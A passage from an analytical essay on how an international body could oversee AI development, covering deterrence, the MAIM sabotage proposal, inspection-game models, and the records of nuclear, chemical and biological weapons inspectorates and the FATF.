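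A country facing penalties might prefer to leave the agreement. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing country must hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce, and mention that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters to shut them down permanently. Each would have to trust the other not to use the switch during an unrelated crisis.

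### The Security Council and economic sanctions

A body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions or authorise force. Nine of its fifteen members must agree, and any of the five permanent members can veto the decision. A referral could bring action within weeks against a small country with no powerful allies. It would be almost useless against the United States or China, since each could veto any action against itself.

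Governments can impose sanctions alone or in groups, without the Security Council. The council in the draft by Scher and colleagues could call for sanctions but would depend on member governments to carry them out. A finance ministry can freeze a company's assets overnight, but a trade embargo may take years to do serious damage, and past embargoes have a mixed record.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that penalties would have to be very strong, and might have to apply even to small violations, because a country that expects AI to give it control over its rivals would accept large losses. But severe sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. A government that buys most of its chips or AI services from the violator may threaten an embargo and then not impose it.

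### Sabotage, force and mutual threats

Scher and colleagues would also let members use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres to stop someone from developing superintelligence. One government could decide to do this alone, within hours if necessary. It would need credible evidence, and except in an emergency it should first try measures such as sanctions. It would have to explain its target publicly, say what would end the attack, and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

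The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards. Since the council's initiatives need the agreement of both the United States and China, either country could apparently block condemnation of its own attack. The rule also doesn't cover most misuse. A group that adapted an existing model to help make a biological weapon would not be developing superintelligence, so this article would not authorise force against it.

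Governments have attacked weapons programmes without any such agreement. The United States and Israel reportedly used a cyberweapon called Stuxnet to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and both bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of such attacks to keep rivals from racing to superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed about to gain AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would disable its project. They might begin by secretly interfering with its training runs and, if that failed, attack its data centres. Each government would decide for itself when to act. If all of them expected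 such a project to be disabled, none would have much reason to start one.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that countries would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they thought their survival was at stake, and that suitable measures could turn this impulse into a stable arrangement.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the arrangement would be stable only if each side could both see enough of the other's work and sabotage it. Critics doubt both conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress would be harder to observe than the proposal assumes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the basic threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without nuclear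 weapons.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry more about what happens if the threat is credible. A government might fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival's best model was being trained there. If better security made sabotage impossible, missiles might be the only threat left. They also expect the arrangement to be temporary, since better algorithms and chips would eventually let a country make the same progress without a large data centre. They still think the arrangement deserves study because a race could also lead to war, and even a temporary delay would give researchers time to make AI safer.

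*Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, examines how the proposal would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence. It explains that an agreement to halt AI development assumes other countries can both detect dangerous progress and stop it. An oversight body could help with detection, and its evidence might prevent an attack on a data centre that is complying. Gathering chips into declared facilities, as Scher and colleagues propose, would also make the chips easier to disable, but the records of those facilities would show an aggressor where to attack.

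### Finding a project before it succeeds

A violator may be impossible to punish once its project has succeeded. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts a race to artificial general intelligence with a nuclear standoff. A country considering a nuclear first strike has to fear retaliation, and the more destructive the retaliation would be, the more the country must stand to gain to take the risk. In the paper's model of an AI race, whoever first gets a controllable general intelligence dominates everyone else completely, so nobody can retaliate.

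That assumption is extreme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would bring such complete control, and other countries could still punish a government that had secretly built a very good hacking model. But punishment would not undo an attack that had shut down a power grid or recall a model whose weights were already on the internet.

Researchers who study inspections call the time available to detect a violation the critical time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines it as the longest inspectors can take to detect illegal activity if the agreement is to achieve its purpose. For a secret project, this is the time from the first violation until its leaders have what they want, minus the time other countries need to respond.

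Suppose that each year brings a 30 per cent chance of discovery and that the project takes three years. The chance that someone discovers it before it finishes is:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 per cent

If governments then needed a year to agree on a response and carry it out, only discoveries in the first two years would come early enough, and the chance of one would fall to 51 per cent. A project that takes six months would have only a 16 per cent chance of being discovered before it finished. A ten-year project would have a 97 per cent chance, so slowing a secret project by denying it chips also makes it more likely to be discovered before it finishes.

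The calculation assumes that every project is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half the projects have a 60 per cent chance of discovery each year and the other half are hidden so well that nobody ever finds them. The average chance in the first year is still 30 per cent, but after three years inspectors would have found only 47 per cent of the projects. A government that keeps a project secret for a year has probably hidden it well, so the second year may be less risky than the first.

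The draft by Scher and colleagues sets deadlines that are short by the standards of arms control, but a site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the training limit before the government had to answer the first question.

### The odds that deter

Whether the threat of a penalty deters a project depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that someone discovers the project in time.
- *q* is the chance that discovery leads to a penalty that stops the project.
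- *G* is what its leaders gain if it succeeds.
- *L* is what they lose if they suffer the penalty.

The chance of a penalty is *p* times *q*, written *pq*. If the project always succeeds unless other countries penalise it, its leaders can expect to gain:

(1 − *pq*) × *G* − *pq* × *L*

If they would get nothing by staying out, the project makes sense to them only when this result is above zero. The threat therefore deters them when:

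*pq* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose that *G* and *L* are both 10. The chance of a penalty then has to exceed 0.5 to deter the leaders. If the chance of discovery is 0.8 but governments act on only half of their discoveries, *pq* is 0.4 and the project goes ahead. If they act on 80 per cent, *pq* is 0.64 and the threat deters the leaders, even though the inspectors are no better at discovering violations.

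A weak penalty makes deterrence much harder. If *L* is 2, the chance of a penalty has to exceed 0.83, which requires *p* and *q* each to be above 0.91 if they are equal. The table shows how these thresholds change with the size of the penalty when the gain stays at 10.

| Loss if penalised | Chance of a penalty must exceed | *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
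| 10 | 0.50 | Goes ahead | Deterred |
| 20 | 0.33 | Deterred | Deterred |
| 90 | 0.10 | Deterred | Deterred |

Governments become less likely to impose a penalty as it becomes more expensive or dangerous to do so, which means *L* and *q* are not independent. This limits how far a harsher penalty can make up for poor detection, as it appears to in the last row. Raising *L* from 10 to 20 would achieve nothing in the second column if it also lowered *q* from 0.8 to 0.4, since *pq* would then be 0.32, just below what deterrence requires.

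### Certainty and severity

Research on crime gives another reason to doubt that severe penalties can replace good detection. Nagin's review *Deterrence* (2013) finds that greater police presence consistently deters crime, whereas lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises another of his essays, describes the certainty of being caught as "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Even very severe punishment does little to deter criminals who think they are unlikely to be caught.

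A paper published by NSI (2024), a research company, ranks the speed of punishment as a deterrent below its certainty but above its severity. A body that could quickly impose moderate penalties, such as suspending access to cloud services, might therefore deter more violations than one that threatened a total embargo after years of debate.

Most of this evidence concerns individuals who break domestic law. A government planning a secret AI project has advisers and time to think, so it may pay more attention to severe penalties than a burglar does. But I wouldn't assume that governments always calculate well, especially when they feel threatened.

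One explanation for why certainty matters is that people think less of an offender who is caught, even without a formal punishment. Governments have reputations too, and might lose trade deals or allies if exposed. Suppose the project's leaders lose *C* from exposure alone. In the example where *G* and *L* are 10, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.5, the leaders can expect to gain 2 before counting this loss. Their probability of being exposed is 0.8, so a *C* above 2.5 would deter them. A public report could therefore deter some governments even if everyone expected the Security Council to do nothing.

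### Lessons from inspection games

The deterrence condition treats the inspectors' behaviour as fixed, but inspectors and violators respond to each other. Game theorists have studied this interaction since the 1960s, starting with arms control (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir 2002, *Inspection games*). *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus 2004) describes a version in which the inspector would most like to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them with as high a probability and as early as possible.

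In the simplest inspection game, the inspector doesn't want to pay for a visit if the other player is obeying the rules, and the other player wants to break them only if no visit is coming. Neither can settle on one choice, because the other would take advantage of it. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that both players choose at random in the only equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Some violations therefore continue.

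The game also allows for an inspector visiting a violator and finding nothing. At the equilibrium, the chance of an inspection multiplied by the chance that it detects the violation equals the illegal gain divided by the gain plus the fine, the same ratio as *G* / (*G* + *L*). If the gain and the fine are equal and inspections detect 80 per cent of violations, inspectors have to visit 62.5 per cent of the time to remove the advantage of cheating. If inspections detect only 40 per cent, even constant inspections will not remove it.

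*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) discusses the strange result that, in the standard game, doubling the penalty for violations does not make them less common. The rate of violations equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for finding a violation. If an inspection costs 1 and a discovery is worth 5, people break the rules 20 per cent of the time. Doubling the penalty halves the number of inspections needed to deter them, so inspectors do fewer until cheating is attractive again.

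Real inspectors and governments are unlikely to adjust so precisely, and the paper itself goes on to use a model in which behaviour evolves over time. But the formula shows why the political trouble that follows an inspection of a great power is a practical problem for an oversight body. If that trouble raised the cost of inspecting to 4 while a discovery was still worth 5, the predicted rate of violations would be 80 per cent. Routine inspections would cause less trouble, because nobody has to justify each one separately.

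The results improve if inspectors can commit to a random schedule. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies an inspector who has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period, and a violator who keeps count of how many remain. Suppose there are four inspections in twelve months, each certain to catch a violation that month, and a violator who is caught loses as much as a successful one gains. If the violator wants to cheat only once and both sides play optimally, von Stengel's formula gives the violator an expected gain of 42 per cent of what success would bring. With eight inspections, this falls to 4 per cent.

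If the inspector can credibly commit to the same random schedule in advance, the other player obeys the rules while any inspections remain. After the last one, nothing discourages cheating. This matters for the draft by Scher and colleagues, which allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country unless the Executive Council raises the limit. A country that had received all 20 by September would know it was probably safe from another until January. It might even do something suspicious but legal to use up the inspections early. The body could avoid this by keeping some inspections in reserve or making the limit harder to predict.

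### Fear, mistakes and people with nothing to lose

The deterrence condition assumes that a government loses nothing by staying out. A government that fears its rival is secretly building a decisive weapon sees the choice differently. Suppose it expects to lose an amount *R* if it obeys the rules. The threat of a penalty then deters it only when:

*pq* > (*G* + *R*) / (*G* + *L*)

With *G* and *L* both at 10 and *R* at 4, the chance of a penalty has to exceed 0.7. Setting *p* and *q* both to 0.8 is no longer enough, because together they give a chance of only 0.64. If *R* is as large as *L*, even a penalty that is certain to follow cannot deter the project, because obeying looks at least as bad as being penalized.

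Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the same problem with a table of payoffs. People who favour racing believe that a country does best by racing alone, second best if both countries hold back, third best if both race and worst if only its rival races. On that view, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a country gains no more by racing alone than it does if both hold back, and that a race is worse than its supporters believe. With their payoffs, a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race, but one that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too.

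An oversight body can therefore lower *R* and remove a reason to cheat by showing each country that its rival is obeying the rules. The basic condition leaves out this benefit. Even inspections that find nothing can help in this way, as long as the rival believes the results.

Leaders may also misjudge their chances. If the true value of *pq* is 0.64 but a government believes it is 0.4, the project in the earlier example goes ahead and probably fails. Other countries would still have to deal with the danger while it lasted. A body could correct the mistake by publicising past discoveries, but if it revealed too much about how it made them, it would help the next violator hide. The opposite mistake can help deterrence, since a government that overestimates the inspectors may never attempt a violation, but a single well-known failure could end that advantage.

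Some people cannot be deterred. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence requires an adversary who can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change course to avoid punishment. The paper is discussing an AI outside human control, but the same problem arises with a group that welcomes death. If *L* is zero, the required chance of a penalty is 1, so anything less than a certain penalty will fail to deter the group. If police found and stopped 64 per cent of such plots, they would still prevent many attacks without deterring any.

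A group that no one can identify is also hard to threaten. The reseller that Anthropic banned came back under new identities within days, and sanctions would have meant little to a business that could change its name so easily. An oversight body would do better to put pressure on those it can find, such as the government of the country where the group works or the company that rents chips to it. They have something to lose and can watch the group more closely than any international inspector. But if the group has only a downloaded model and a few computers, those governments and companies may not know about it either.

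### How much total risk could fall

A body that deters most secret state projects could still have only a modest effect on overall misuse. The effect depends on how much of the risk comes from secret development, from hosted models, and from models whose weights are outside the developer's control.

The table combines the shares and reductions using invented numbers, because nobody has reliable estimates of either. The body is assumed to halve the risk from secret development, reduce misuse of hosted models by a quarter, and reduce misuse of open-weight or stolen models by a twentieth.

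| Kind of misuse | Reduction | Share of risk in case A | Contribution in case A | Share of risk in case B | Contribution in case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret development | 50% | 20% | 10 points | 60% | 30 points |
| Hosted models | 25% | 40% | 10 points | 20% | 5 points |
| Open-weight or stolen models | 5% | 40% | 2 points | 20% | 1 point |
| **Total risk** | | | **Falls by 22%** | | **Falls by 36%** |

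The same body is much more useful in case B because inspections and penalties work best against large projects. If it had no power over secret development and only improved the safeguards on existing models, total risk would fall by 12 per cent in case A and 6 per cent in case B. The choice between an inspectorate and a testing network therefore depends partly on where the danger comes from.

The calculation also assumes that people the body stops do not try another way. In case A, better safeguards on hosted models remove 10 points of risk. If half of that misuse moved to open-weight models, where the body can do very little, total risk would fall by about 17 per cent instead of 22. If open-weight models became capable enough to account for 70 per cent of the risk, with 20 per cent from hosted models and 10 per cent from secret development, the reduction would be less than 14 per cent even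 if nobody switched.

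## What earlier international bodies achieved

The percentages in that example are invented because no AI oversight body has a record to measure, but international oversight of weapons and banking has a long one. Inspectors have generally been good at checking what governments declared but poor at finding what governments hid.

### Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected most countries' nuclear sites since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to make any, and they must let inspectors check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, because it lacked effective verification and several countries with active weapons programmes had not joined.

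Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in the 1980s inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. They found the declared reactor fuel where it should have been. Meanwhile, thousands of people were working on a secret programme to enrich uranium, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors did not go into those buildings because their job was to check declared material.

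International inspectors learned about Iraq's nuclear weapons programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere. A defector described the enrichment machines, and American intelligence suggested where to look. In June inspectors photographed trucks carrying the machines away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Over the next few years the inspectors dismantled the programme.

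Even the nuclear material that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was checking in Iraq was less secure than it appeared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to extract the highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel and build one bomb before other countries could react. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found nothing missing. The Gulf War interrupted the plan two months later, and the IAEA learned of it only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

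In 1997 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers in countries that accept it. Those countries must also declare their uranium mines, their factories for enrichment equipment and more of their nuclear research. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can take samples in more places. More than 140 countries have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary. Gibbons (2021) notes that Egypt refused it and still obtained Chinese and Russian help for a planned nuclear plant. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by making chip exports conditional on inspections, if every major exporter agreed.

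Iraq also shows that governments may ignore inspectors who are right. In March 2003 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later, and their own searches later found no such programme.

### North Korea, Libya and Syria

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors start work until 1992. It told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. To check this, the inspectors took particle samples in the laboratory. Plutonium from a reactor slowly decays into americium. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. The samples gave several dates, which meant that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted and probably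 had more of it.

American satellite images also showed two sites where North Korea seemed to be storing the waste. In February 1993, the agency demanded to inspect them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It later suspended its withdrawal, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production under inspection until late 2002. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had caught the violation within months of starting work there, but other countries never found a response that permanently stopped the programme.

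In Libya, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited a declared research reactor but did not discover that the government was buying uranium enrichment equipment from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan. American and British intelligence agencies had infiltrated the network. Libya had already begun secret talks with both governments when they intercepted a ship carrying parts for its nuclear weapons programme in October 2003. Libya gave up the programme that December, and the IAEA then helped verify that it had done so.

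Syria built a nuclear reactor, apparently with North Korean help, and never declared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Israeli intelligence found it, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in September 2007. Inspectors from the agency visited in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the site, and still found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor and referred the case to the Security Council, which took no action.

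### Iran since 2002

An exiled opposition group revealed two undeclared Iranian nuclear sites in August 2002. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then took samples, examined records and questioned officials, and uncovered years of unreported work. The agency referred Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the council imposed sanctions.

The sanctions led to negotiations and eventually to a 2015 agreement, under which Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted more extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The agreement took effect in 2016, but the United States left it in 2018 (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). The first Trump administration argued that Iran had given too little and that the inspections were inadequate. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021, close to the level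 used in weapons.

The agency could still measure much of this. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing. By the agency's criteria, that would be enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The day before the bombing began, Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on the 13th but have still not seen it. Weiss's *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is.

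Iran has not let IAEA inspectors return to the bombed sites since June 2025, Murphy (2026) reported on 19 November in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. A second war, which began in February 2026, also hit nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power plant in September, but they cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has now or where it is. As Libnanews notes, this is not evidence that Iran has diverted any. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council again that month, according to Weiss.

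The bombing may have set Iran's programme back, but it also left the agency unable to monitor the most sensitive material. An attack on a declared data centre could have the same effect if the host country then expelled the inspectors.

### How long the programmes stayed hidden

Governments and intelligence agencies sometimes knew about these programmes before they became public, and the starting dates are approximate. Even so, the table suggests that discovery can be slow.

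| Secret work | Started | Exposed | Years hidden | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq: uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 | A defector, American intelligence and inspectors with special powers |
| North Korea: undeclared plutonium | About 1989 | 1992 | 3 | The agency's inspectors |
| Iran: uranium enrichment | About 1985 | 2002 | 17 | An exiled opposition group |
| Libya: uranium enrichment | About 1995 | 2003 | 8 | American and British intelligence |
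| Syria: reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Israeli intelligence |

The agency made only one of the five discoveries under its ordinary powers. In the other cases it was more useful afterwards, when it could confirm what others had claimed and work out how far the programme had gone. Four of the five programmes began before the Additional Protocol existed, and Syria had not accepted it, so the table doesn't show how well inspectors with the protocol's wider powers would have done.

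It also leaves out undiscovered programmes and those that governments never started because they feared inspectors. The second group could be large, since more than 30 countries have explored nuclear weapons and only nine have them today.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But the Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes North Korea as a member that evaded the treaty's controls. Both descriptions are fair, since North Korea obtained its first plutonium as a member but tested a bomb only after leaving.

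This record was good enough for nuclear weapons partly because they take so long to build. The median in the table is eight years, so inspectors who needed three years to find a violation could still be in time. But a secret AI project with 1,000 H100s could exceed the strictest proposed training limit in a month.

### Chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons stockpiles its members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. It opened in 1997 under a convention that bans chemical weapons for all members, including the great powers, and requires them to declare their stockpiles and destroy them under inspection. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline.

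The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is probably the best example of an international body confirming that governments have got rid of a whole class of weapons. But some of those governments wanted to do so anyway. The US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, years before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed.

The OPCW also could not be sure that governments had declared all their chemical weapons. In September 2017 it confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a nerve agent that the Soviet Union had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In 2011, Libya's new government found chemical weapons that Muammar Gaddafi had not declared.

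Syria is the clearest failure. Its forces killed hundreds of people with sarin, a nerve agent, in August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the convention within weeks. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy. OPCW experts soon noticed that the declaration did not match the samples they had taken or what Syrian officials told them. They spent years asking for explanations, and in April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people.

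International investigators blamed the Syrian government for that attack. Russia then ended their mandate with a Security Council veto, so OPCW members set up a new team to identify attackers. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but as Wasil explains, stronger measures failed in the Security Council because Russia supported Syria. Inspectors gained much freer access only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

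The inspections still removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals during a civil war, and the samples gave other governments good evidence that Syria was lying. But the inspections did not prevent further attacks by a government that still had some chemicals and a powerful ally.

Wasil finds that the response was even weaker when the suspect was a great power. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia faced American sanctions and lost its seat on the OPCW's council, but the organisation did not formally investigate the accusation.

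The convention also lets a member request a challenge inspection of another with as little as 12 hours' notice, and several AI proposals include inspections modeled on these. In the convention's first 25 years no member requested one, even though some openly accused others of cheating. They may have feared finding nothing, revealing their intelligence sources or receiving a challenge in return. An AI body that relied on members to request such inspections might carry out few of them.

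### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, many in an organisation called Biopreparat that supposedly made civilian medicines. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence agencies suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists accepted this explanation.

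Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The convention never gave outsiders a right to see the laboratories.

Comparing the two conventions does not isolate the effect of inspections. Iraq hid its nuclear work from inspectors, so the Soviet Union might have hidden its biological work too. But inspectors could have asked why a medicine factory needed such large fermenters and so many guards, and the Soviet government would have had to invent an explanation.

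Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose American companies' secrets. Inspection is difficult partly because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria. Anyone designing inspections for AI will face similar problems.

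### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. They had already killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto the previous June. The group's members included trained chemists, and it had a lot of money and a purpose-built chemical plant. It bought its materials through its own companies.

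The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force when Aum Shinrikyo built its sarin plant near Mount Fuji. Even if it had been, inspectors would probably not have found the plant. They routinely visit military sites and factories that governments have declared, and the Japanese government did not know the plant existed. A challenge inspection would have required another country to suspect that particular building.

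Local people were better placed to notice signs of the group's work. Neighbours complained about fumes and dying plants in July 1994, and police later found traces of a sarin by-product in the soil nearby. Police were planning to raid the group's buildings when the group attacked the subway, partly to disrupt the investigation.

An international agreement could still have helped by requiring better national laws. Japan had no specific law against producing sarin when the group made it. The convention obliges members to make private production of chemical weapons a crime and to monitor some of the chemicals involved. Japan passed a law on sarin a month after the attack and ratified the convention later that year. If such laws had existed earlier, police might have had grounds to search the plant after the first complaints.

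A small group that adapts an open-weight model would be even harder to find, since it would produce no fumes. Aum's limited skill also saved many lives. Its sarin was impure, its members released it by piercing plastic bags with umbrellas, and its earlier attempt to spread anthrax failed because the group used a harmless vaccine strain. Help from an AI model in identifying those mistakes could have made the attacks much worse.

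### Listing countries that tolerate money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) tries to stop criminals through national law. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 without a treaty. It sets standards against money laundering, sends experts to evaluate how well each country meets them, and publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. It cannot fine anyone, but banks are more suspicious of customers from listed countries.

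FATF's lists have led countries to change their laws. It put 15 countries and territories on its first list in 2000 and added eight more the next year. By October 2006 it had removed all 23 after they made reforms. In 2019 the political scientist Julia Morse found that countries on a later list were more likely to make financing terrorism a crime, and that pressure from financial markets helped explain why. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that a listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Some of that fall may have other causes, since badly run banks may worry investors even without a listing.

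It is much harder to show that the laws reduce money laundering, because nobody knows how much money is laundered. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of it. This suggests that most criminals who try to launder money succeed, though the laws might still reduce laundering by discouraging others from trying.

In one experiment, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients followed international standards requiring them to identify their customers. They sent more than 7,000 emails to such firms around the world, posing as customers who wanted to remain anonymous, some with obvious signs of corruption or terrorism. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries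 such as the United States, which had helped to write them.

An AI body could use both methods. It could list countries whose developers have poor safeguards, which would probably lead to new laws if investors and customers paid attention. It could then have testers pose as malicious customers to find out whether the laws had changed anything. The tests would work only for hosted models, but they could cover models from the countries that wrote the rules.

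### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Case histories can mislead because people remember dramatic failures and learn little about violations that never happened. In 2022, Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues therefore published a combined analysis of statistical studies of treaties with more than two members. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 suitable studies. Only 82 gave enough detail for the main analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

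*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Among these treaties, only enforcement mechanisms seemed to improve results, while oversight, transparency and complaint procedures did not.

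That finding is discouraging for an AI body that could only inspect and report. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier explained that enforcement means a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific penalty. The Security Council can do this in theory, but its permanent members can protect themselves and their allies. Automatic trade restrictions, like those in the certification scheme by Trager and colleagues, would come closer to the kind of enforcement the study found useful.

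Treaties also seemed to have more effect when fewer countries negotiated them, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than five. This would favour starting an AI agreement with the few countries that make advanced models and chips. However, the study excluded treaties with two members, so it does not cover an agreement between only the United States and China.

Treaties also appeared to have larger effects when researchers measured them from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change governments' behavior more than the later legal steps do. If so, talks on AI could be useful before any inspectorate exists. But governments may sign a treaty just after deciding to change policy for other reasons, which would make signing look more effective than it was.

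The result for oversight is an average over treaties on child labour, pollution and weapons, so it is weak evidence about the effect of inspectors who can take samples at a nuclear plant. Governments also do not choose enforcement at random. They may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, in which case the penalties would appear to cause compliance that would have happened anyway. Poirier and Hoffman call for more and better studies of when particular mechanisms work.

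### Countries that never wanted the bomb

The same problem affects every comparison between members of a treaty and outsiders. Suppose 20 out of 100 countries want nuclear weapons. The other 80 all join a treaty, and so do four of the 20. Of the countries that want weapons, half of the members and half of the outsiders start a programme.

Eight of the 16 outsiders (50 per cent) then have a programme, compared with two of the 84 members (about 2 per cent). The treaty looks extremely effective even though it has changed nothing. Researchers call this a selection problem, because countries join or stay out for reasons connected with the outcome.

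Selection can also hide a real effect of the NPT. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes how inspections and possible sanctions can hold back countries that want weapons but joined because of pressure from allies or the promise of nuclear technology. A country's leaders may also join sincerely and leave their successors bound by a promise they regret. From outside, all these countries may look as if they never wanted weapons, since none has a reason to admit its ambitions.

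The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate these explanations in 2016. They used countries' known characteristics to estimate how likely each was to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They matched each member in a given year with a similar country that had not joined, and compared how often the two groups pursued nuclear weapons.

Among countries at high risk of seeking the bomb, the estimated chance of pursuing it in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. If those chances stayed the same every year, the chance of starting within ten years would be:

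- Non-members: 1 − 0.9335¹⁰ ≈ 50 per cent
- Members: 1 − 0.9886¹⁰ ≈ 11 per cent

This would be a very large effect, but the estimate depends on how well the study matched similar countries. Two countries can have similar economies, enemies and governments while only one has leaders who privately want a bomb. If such leaders also tend to stay out of the treaty, the estimate overstates the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that these hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result, and CSIS considers their study the most credible statistical answer so far.

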